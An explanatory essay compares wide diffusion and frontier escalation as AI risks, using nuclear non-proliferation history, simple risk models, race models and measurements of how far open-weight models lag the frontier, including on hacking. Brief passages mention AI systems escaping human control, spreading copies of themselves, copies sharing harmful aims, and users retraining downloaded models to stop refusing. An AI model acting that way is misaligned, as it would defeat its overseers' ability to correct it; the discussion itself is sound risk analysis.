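# Whether wide diffusion of capable AI or escalation at the frontier poses the greater risk

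## What do horizontal and vertical proliferation mean, and how do they apply to AI?

Arms control specialists divide nuclear proliferation into two kinds. Horizontal proliferation happens when a state that had no nuclear weapons gets them. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, is an example. Vertical proliferation happens when states that already have nuclear weapons build more or better ones, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

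Artificial intelligence (AI) can also proliferate in both ways. Horizontal proliferation, or wide diffusion, happens when a given capability reaches more people, firms and states. Vertical proliferation, or frontier escalation, happens when the leading developers build ever stronger systems. Either could contribute to a catastrophe, and people who work on AI risk disagree about which is more likely to cause one. Governments had a similar disagreement about nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and it shaped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

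### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It classes parties that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and all others as non-nuclear-weapon states.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make its own. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities, to verify that no material goes to weapons. The nuclear-weapon states took on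 no such duty for their own facilities.

All of that concerns horizontal proliferation. Only Article VI, a single sentence, addresses vertical proliferation. It commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it doesn't limit warheads, set a deadline or require inspections. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, an annotated guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the disarmament obligation as vague and undefined.

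### Where the two terms came from

The imbalance goes back to the treaty's beginnings. According to the teaching site Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), its first backers in the late 1950s mainly feared that new nuclear states might set off wars between the superpowers or between smaller countries. The draft the United States proposed in August 1965 reflected this fear. Its articles dealt with the transfer and acquisition of weapons, and only the preamble mentioned existing arsenals.

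Eight non-aligned states (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, now Egypt) answered a month later. In their joint memorandum, included in the United Nations' *Report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1965), they called a non-proliferation treaty "only a means to an end", the end being disarmament. They wanted any ban on the spread of nuclear weapons to be accompanied or soon followed by steps to halt the arms race and reduce stocks. On 19 November, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965), which required "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

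At the United Nations' *First Committee, 1436th Meeting* (1966), India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, set out the distinction without yet using the words "horizontal" and "vertical". He used "dissemination" for the giving and receiving of weapons, and argued that "proliferation" also covered continued manufacture by the existing nuclear powers. He accepted that new nuclear states would make the world less stable, but said the arms race among the existing powers was a far greater danger.

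Both terms appear in Sondhi (1967), a report on a seminar held in New Delhi in November 1966. Sondhi reports that India's vice-president, Zakir Hussain, who opened the seminar, regretted that the great powers cared only about "horizontal proliferation" and overlooked "vertical proliferation". Sondhi may have been paraphrasing, and the terms may well be older.

When the superpowers presented a joint draft in 1967, Trivedi found no balance in it "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). A revised draft did include an Article VI. Sweden's Alva Myrdal compared it with an earlier Mexican proposal and listed what it left out, including a clear undertaking to reach further agreements and any mention of a ban on all nuclear tests. In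 the same speech, recorded in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968), she requested only two small additions to Article VI itself, the phrase "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". Both are in the final treaty.

The non-aligned states won some wording but no limits. According to *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, India stayed out of the treaty, objecting among other things that it put no time limit on vertical proliferation. The complaint has lasted. After the treaty's 2026 review conference became the third in a row to end without agreement, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

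### The basic terms in AI

The AI systems at issue are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a model with software that repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's performance on large amounts of data. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why compute has mattered so much to policy. More compute has reliably produced better models, so the strongest have come from a few companies with huge data centres that are hard to hide. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls over time, by about a thousandfold in five years according to one projection Kembery cites.

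A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, released or not. As better models appear, a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton regards training compute as a workable proxy for the frontier but wants definitions that keep up with what models can do.

Models also differ in how outsiders can access them. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, so the developer can monitor customers' requests and the model's answers, or cut a customer off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own hardware and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. This difference affects model safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according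 to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control is harm caused by AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and cannot correct.

Misuse and loss of control correspond only roughly to wide diffusion and frontier escalation, respectively. A leading state, for example, could misuse a frontier model against its rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also links diffusion to loss of control, because a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange as more actors become able to do frontier development.

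### Placing AI systems on a grid

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of proliferation fit together. Suppose a company trains a model that is better than any before it at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in common software. At first only some of its staff can run the model, but the company then sells access to millions of customers through a closed service. Later, a government trains its own model with the same skill. Eventually another developer does too, and posts the weights online. By then the first company has a stronger model, so the government's model and the downloadable one are both behind the frontier.

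| | Behind the frontier | At or near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actors** | A state builds its own model, behind the leaders | A laboratory keeps a new model unreleased |
| **Many actors** | Anyone can download a new open-weight model | Customers use a closed service |

Horizontal proliferation is movement from the top row to the bottom. It also includes another actor joining the top row, such as the state in the example. Vertical proliferation is what the leaders do in the right-hand column, where each new model raises the standard for everyone else.

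A model is "behind the frontier" only relative to the most capable models of its time. All four systems in the example are equally skilled at breaking into software. The downloadable model is as capable as the secret one was when new, although defenders have had some time to prepare. How much time they get depends on the capability lag, the delay between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model or another follower reaching it.

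The state's place is the least settled. If it caught up with the leading companies, it would move to the top right. This would be horizontal proliferation, because one more actor would have the capability, and also vertical proliferation, because one more competitor would be pushing the frontier forward.

### Three degrees of having a model

The grid counts actors as though each either has a capability or lacks it. In practice, people can have a model to different degrees.

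A customer of a closed service can use the model within the limits the developer enforces. Someone who downloads the weights can also modify the model, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Building a successor takes much more compute, data and skilled staff, or an AI system good enough to do part of the research. A million customers and a million downloads therefore represent very different amounts of diffusion, and neither number measures how many people can develop new models.

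Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly distinguishes between handing over a weapon, handing over control of it and helping someone make one. None of these closely matches a closed AI service, because the customer gets much of the benefit while the supplier keeps control.

However, people can move from one of these degrees to another. A user can become a builder through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kembery describes how Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Unlike a stolen warhead, a copied model might also help its new owner do AI research and build a better model. For this reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the spread of such systems as dangerous even where they have no direct harmful use.

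### Where the nuclear terms fit badly

"Vertical" has a somewhat different meaning in AI, where escalation consists mainly of building better systems rather than more of them. Each additional warhead needs scarce material, whereas another copy of a finished model costs almost nothing to make. Quantity still matters somewhat, because compute limits how many copies can run at once. The nuclear powers also built better systems. Trivedi complained to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament about "wider, newer and more ominous systems", and Myrdal's examples of escalation were new types of weapon, including missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

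AI also has no dividing line as clear as the NPT's, which separates states by whether they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. AI capability comes in degrees and varies from task to task, so any list of "frontier" actors needs constant revision.

The leaders in AI are mostly companies, while the parties to the NPT are states. A government that wanted to slow frontier escalation would have to act on firms, and people disagree about how. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws apply to large developers as organisations rather than to particular models or uses.

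The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI system may itself be a source of danger. Nuclear planners have to worry about accidents and unauthorised launches, but not about a warhead with aims of its own. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) includes "self-proliferation", in which an AI system spreads copies of itself, among the ways capability might spread. This would be horizontal proliferation without a human supplier, which the NPT's categories of supplier and recipient do not cover. It remains a hypothesis about future systems.

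### Why the order of restriction matters

Governments and companies have limited staff, money and political support for restricting AI, and the available measures address different kinds of proliferation. Compute thresholds apply once a training run passes a set amount of compute. They catch the largest developers but can miss small models with dangerous capabilities, which is Kembery's main worry about relying on them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Governance Challenges Part 3 Proliferation* suggests restricting or staging the open release of high-risk models. Limiting the publication of weights in this way would slow diffusion, but a laboratory could still train stronger models in private.

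*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* says that slower diffusion gives developers time to establish safety practices before more actors reach the frontier. But restrictions can also reduce safety, because wider access can strengthen defences against misuse. The paper leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from wider access.

Sexton wants policy to manage the risks of both frontier and non-frontier AI while preserving an American lead over China. These goals conflict, because keeping the lead means continuing to push the frontier. A government that fears diffusion most might accept continued frontier development and concentrate on preventing the release or theft of model weights. If escalation is the greater danger, the government should start with the training runs of its own leading companies.

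## How can the danger from many weak actors be compared with the danger from a few strong ones?

"Greater risk" has at least four meanings, so people who agree about how dangerous each AI developer and user is can still disagree about which kind of proliferation to fear more. It can mean a higher chance that any catastrophe happens, or more expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the deaths in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It can also mean a higher chance of an outcome from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. For a government deciding how to spend its next million dollars, it can mean the risk that the money would reduce more.

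### The chance that someone causes a catastrophe

Suppose that each of n actors has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the actors are independent of one another. The probability that a particular actor causes none is 1 − p, and the probability that all n cause none is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five frontier developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the formula gives a 9.6% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.98^5). If 100,000 people can use some widely available model and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the result is 9.5%. With these invented probabilities, the two groups pose about the same risk, even though one developer is as dangerous as 20,000 users.

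As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly n times p, which is 0.1 for both groups. When n is large, a small change in p therefore makes a large difference to the total. The yearly risk would be 63% if each user's chance were one in 100,000, but 1% if it were one in ten million. At any of these values, a given user will almost certainly do no harm, so it is hard to know which is right. The 2% for developers is no more certain, because it depends partly on systems that do not exist yet.

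### How severity changes the ranking

The two groups pose different dangers once their catastrophes differ in severity. Suppose a catastrophe caused by a user kills 10 million people, while one caused by a developer kills 1 million but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of also producing a permanent dictatorship. Suppose also that a government has the budget to either halve the risk at one developer or stop one in every 200 attacks by users.

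| Measure, per year | Five developers | 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any catastrophe | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Chance of an irrecoverable outcome | 0.1% | 0 |
| Expected deaths the budget would prevent | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The users account for ten times as many expected deaths as the developers, but the government would save twice as many lives by spending its budget on a developer as by spending it on users.

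Real attacks also vary enormously in how many people they kill. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier findings on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, in which attacks that killed ten times as many people were about a third as common. If that pattern held for even the largest attacks, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. The paper assumes one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack that large leads to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

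The same pattern implies that a typical attack kills about four people, but that the average death toll is around 140,000 if no attack can kill more than 5 billion. Nearly all the expected deaths come from attacks far larger than any in the record. The paper calls the extrapolation "naive", and it is hard to see how anyone could check it.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies a more detailed version of the formula to individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people in several groups by the shares who would have the skills, would try and would escape detection, then by the chance that an attack spreads and the deaths it would cause. Righetti estimates that if future AI systems taught laboratory skills and helped with planning, and nobody took countermeasures, the yearly chance of such an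 epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

In this estimate, the number of people with the necessary skills grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti expects people without specialist training to be much less likely to try to cause one. Counting new users alone would therefore exaggerate the added danger. The 90% range is wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths, and the estimate excludes attacks by states, so it cannot by itself show whether weak or strong actors are worse.

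### When actors do not fail independently

The same safeguards restrain everyone who uses a given model, so a single flaw can make many users more dangerous at once. Suppose that in one year out of ten, someone publishes a way around those safeguards. In that year each user has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and in other years no chance. Each user's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, because catastrophes are now concentrated in the bad years. Expected deaths stay the same if every catastrophe is equally deadly, but they could well rise, since hospitals and governments would sometimes have to handle several catastrophes at once.

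Developers can also share a flaw. If all five used the same training method and either failed or succeeded together, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 2% instead of 9.6%.

Competition is a different form of dependence. It can raise each developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe, which the formula treats as fixed.

### How many steps stand in the way

Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), compare weak and strong actors in the case of biological attacks. In their model, an actor who intends harm must complete N independent steps to carry out an attack. The chance of completing each step is low for weak actors, rises steeply with power and then levels off. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

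An actor who passes each step in a chain of N steps with probability s completes the chain with probability s^N. The risk from all actors at a given level of power is proportional to their number times s^N. As power rises, the number of actors falls but s^N grows, and it grows faster when the chain is long.

Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though there are far more weak ones. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

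Some illustrative numbers, not taken from their paper, show how strong this effect is. Suppose a strong actor passes each step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3. The strong actor is then 3^8, or 6,561, times as likely to succeed over eight steps, but only 27 times as likely over three. If there were 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, the strong actors would account for about 87% of the risk over eight steps and about 3% over three.

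An AI system that completes some of the steps for its user would therefore shift risk towards weak actors, even if it helped everyone equally. But the steps may not be equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits actors most. Suppose AI help raised the weak actors' chance to 0.9 on seven of the eight steps but left it at 0.001 on the last. One strong actor would still pose as much risk as 900 weak ones. A test that leaves out the hardest step may therefore be a poor measure of the risk, even if it shows that a model helps with most steps.

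Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in producing a truly catastrophic biological agent is so much harder than the others that only well-resourced actors who mean to do harm could complete it. Montague thinks AI would not make this step easier, because the obstacle is a lack of data that attackers could only collect in the real world.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches nearly the opposite ranking. Setting aside AI systems as actors in their own right, the post attributes most of the risk to terrorists and other non-state actors. Its two main reasons are that states are unlikely to deliberately release a disease that could spread back to their own people, and that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because of technical limits, which AI could remove. The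 author admits to relying on "vibes and heuristics" to divide up the risk.

Part of this disagreement is about intent. The chain of steps in Sandberg and Nelson's model starts with an actor who already wants to cause harm, so it leaves out any state that could succeed but doesn't want to try. The rest is about whether the hardest step will stay hard. Policy depends on both questions. Montague wants governments to look for the large, visible research programmes that only strong actors can run, and to drop access controls that burden many harmless people. The forum post favours better AI guardrails and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, partly because these seem more achievable than verifying what states do.

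### Motive and opportunity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a classification around the motives that the chain model takes for granted. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers whether some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance became far stronger. It defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

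Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with unusual motives are enough to devastate civilisation. In Bostrom's example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person could probably not destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Most cities would probably survive if building a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, but if the same effort produced a disease able to kill billions, one successful group would be enough to cause the devastation.

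In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have ordinary reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a nuclear arms race in which whichever side strikes first escapes retaliation. He writes that a handful of actors able to launch a first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to do it. In the formula, wide diffusion is dangerous when n is so large that even a tiny p matters, while escalation is dangerous when incentives raise p, even if n is small.

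The two types roughly match the two kinds of proliferation, but Bostrom describes others that do not. In a type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as with greenhouse gas emissions. This danger comes from wide diffusion but involves no terrorists. In a type-0 vulnerability, people use a technology they reasonably expect to be beneficial, and it accidentally devastates civilisation.

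One of Bostrom's cases closely resembles the argument about frontier AI. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have tested anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts this as type 2a because rivalry gives the actors a reason to accept the risk, even though nobody wants a disaster. An AI company is in a similar position if it builds a system that it thinks has a small chance of escaping control, because a competitor would otherwise build one.

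The economist Robin Hanson objects, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage, whether by guns, germs or hacking. He also warns that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. His objection weakens type 1 as a forecast more than as a category, and Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his types, so his scheme can't be used to judge which is more likely. It is more useful for matching dangers to remedies, since he prescribes close surveillance against easy mass destruction and better ways to settle international disputes against first-strike incentives.

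### Errors by well-meaning actors

More actors can mean more danger even if all of them want the best for humanity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member estimates the action's value, with random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if the most optimistic member mistakes it for a beneficial one.

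Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative, and F the cumulative distribution of the errors. Each member wrongly judges the action good with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before, except that p is now the probability of an honest mistake. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single member misjudges the action about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty.

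Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its design, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the design and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Releasing a model's weights has the same structure. If several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, a release by any one of them makes the others' caution pointless, and nobody can undo the release. Even a handful of developers can create a serious problem, because p can be far larger for honest mistakes than for deliberate mass murder.

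The curse also applies to actions that any member can block. If a pause in frontier development needed every developer's consent, and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, three developers would fail to agree 27% of the time and ten developers 65% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group defer to a majority vote or to existing laws, or at least demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, the estimated value needed to justify action is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for each of two agents, and 1 for each of four. They acknowledge that acting alone has sometimes done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War.

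The calculation also assumes that members make independent errors. If all developers relied on the same faulty safety test, adding another developer would hardly change the chance of a mistake. The model also leaves out rivalry, since it assumes that every member cares only about the common good.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

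A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the change adds ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, while a larger μ lowers it because skill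 then matters more than reduced safety in deciding who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at maximum enmity (e = 1).

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
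| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

Information also generally increases the danger. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, while teams with no information don't have that reason to cut them. Of the two cases in which teams have some information, the one that is usually safer can become the more dangerous when enmity and μ are both low.

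Later work complicates the result on information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce competition as well as increase it, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can stop during the race. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals stop, and firms that can't observe one another well end up waiting for someone else to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues' model misses this benefit of observing rivals because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot make a deal.

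The result on the number of actors has had less scrutiny. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two identical players as the standard assumption in economic models of such races, but acknowledges that the real contest may also involve companies and smaller states. A model with two fixed players cannot show what a third would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues provide some support for the result. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

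### Why the number of developers has a vertical effect

The arrival of another frontier developer is horizontal proliferation, but in the race model it also leads the existing teams to take fewer precautions with the next, more powerful system. The harm therefore comes through vertical proliferation. Although only one team builds the AI in the model, the danger still depends on how many teams try.

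The formula for independent actors doesn't account for how a new developer changes the risk from the others. If a sixth developer joined the five in the first example and everyone's risk stayed at 2%, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise from 9.6% to 11.4%. If the extra competition also raised every developer's risk to 3%, the chance would rise to 16.7%, and about three-quarters of the increase from 9.6% would come from the effect of competition.

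New customers of a closed AI service would not add a team to the race, though they might increase the reward for winning it. To make escalation safer, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would limit the spread of frontier development.

The danger depends on how far the frontier is already ahead of safety research, as well as on the number of teams. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, and that risk disaster whenever the frontier is beyond what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, two tied firms both pause if the frontier is only slightly beyond that level, but race if it is far beyond it.

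The original race model also ends as soon as one team succeeds, so it leaves out followers who catch up later and users who misuse the result. It can help explain why developers might take risks at the frontier, but it cannot be used to compare those risks with the dangers of wide diffusion.

### Defenders and AI systems that act on their own

Wide diffusion gives AI to defenders as well as attackers, but the basic formula, the unilateralist's curse, and the race model all omit defenders. Bostrom allows for them in principle, since one of his vulnerabilities can close when protective technology becomes affordable. Righetti includes the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but keeps it constant when AI makes attackers more capable. In Sandberg and Nelson's chain, making one step much harder might help defenders more than making several steps slightly harder.

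The danger from many weak actors also depends on how soon defenders are ready. If a model spread from 100,000 users to 1 million, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to 63%. If the same model helped defenders stop 90% of attacks from the first day, the risk would return to 9.5%. If defenders needed six months to prepare, the first-year risk would be 42%. A longer capability lag could therefore reduce the danger even if the same people eventually got the model.

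AI systems that act on their own fit these models even less well. The race model includes the possibility that an AI causes a disaster, but reduces it to a single probability that depends on the winning team's precautions. The other models count people and organisations. The forum post on biological risk treats AI systems as a separate class of actor that might end up more dangerous than terrorists, states and careless scientists.

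It is unclear how many actors the copies of one AI model amount to, because they are not independent in the way that people are. Suppose 100,000 copies are running and each has a one-in-a-million chance of developing harmful aims. If the aims arise separately in each copy, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one copy develops them, but probably only one would. If the aims come from the copies' shared training, the chance is only one in a million, but all 100,000 would have them and could act together as a single powerful actor.

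## How quickly does frontier capability reach everyone else?

In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Defenders have had roughly that long between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

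### Measuring the lag in general capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of about three months since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The lag varied a great deal. No open-weight model caught up with GPT-4 for about 14 months, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

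In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method to measure the lag for the year so far. For each day, it calculated how long the closed frontier had been ahead of the best open-weight model then available, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag would be six months if catching up meant scoring higher than a closed model, rather than being statistically hard to tell apart from it.

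The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the earlier method counted only the capability levels that open-weight models had already reached, so it left out any gap that had not yet closed.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is largely the same gap as the one between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The average is probably longer here because the comparison leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama and uses a stricter test of equality, which requires scores to be within one point of each other.

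### Measuring the lag in hacking ability

The UK AISI's first public estimate of the lag covers only cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill such as reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

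AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. It's also unclear whether a model that stalls on one lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at keeping a long plan going.

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would make similar jumps, but at least one since has. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October matched a closed model from June on three new, better-protected cyber ranges. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was four months to the model's launch and five to the release of its weights.

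Epoch AI's estimate for cyber is a little longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of the index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

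### Why the estimates differ

The two cyber estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI counts from the release of a closed model to the release of the open-weight model that matches it. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, by which time GLM-5.3 had been out for at least two months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were already discussing it in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* on 21 August. That was five and a half months after GPT-5.4's release on 5 March, a gap within AISI's range.

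Both ways of counting are useful. The time between releases is how much warning defenders get before a capability becomes downloadable. Counting back from today shows how far someone with the best open-weight model is behind the frontier, and that gap grows every day until the next open release.

The lag also depends on the type of capability, but the evidence so far conflicts on whether cyber capability spreads faster or slower than general capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a lag of six months overall and four in cyber, while Epoch's figures are four months overall and six to seven in cyber.

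The choice of benchmarks affects every estimate. Cloutier and colleagues argue against judging models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. For instance, a test can no longer show a gap between models once most of them get nearly full marks. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. This would make the lag measured on public benchmarks too short. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag, because its staff didn't try to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

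### What unreleased models hide

All of these estimates start from a closed model's release date, although its developer had the model earlier. Some models are never released. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that a model outsiders can't test gets no score. Epoch's data include one such model, a Google DeepMind mathematics system listed as unreleased, with no score.

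The true gap between the leaders and everyone else is larger than the gap measured from public launches. If a company used a model privately for two months before launching it, and an open-weight model matched it four months after the launch, the public would be six months behind the company.

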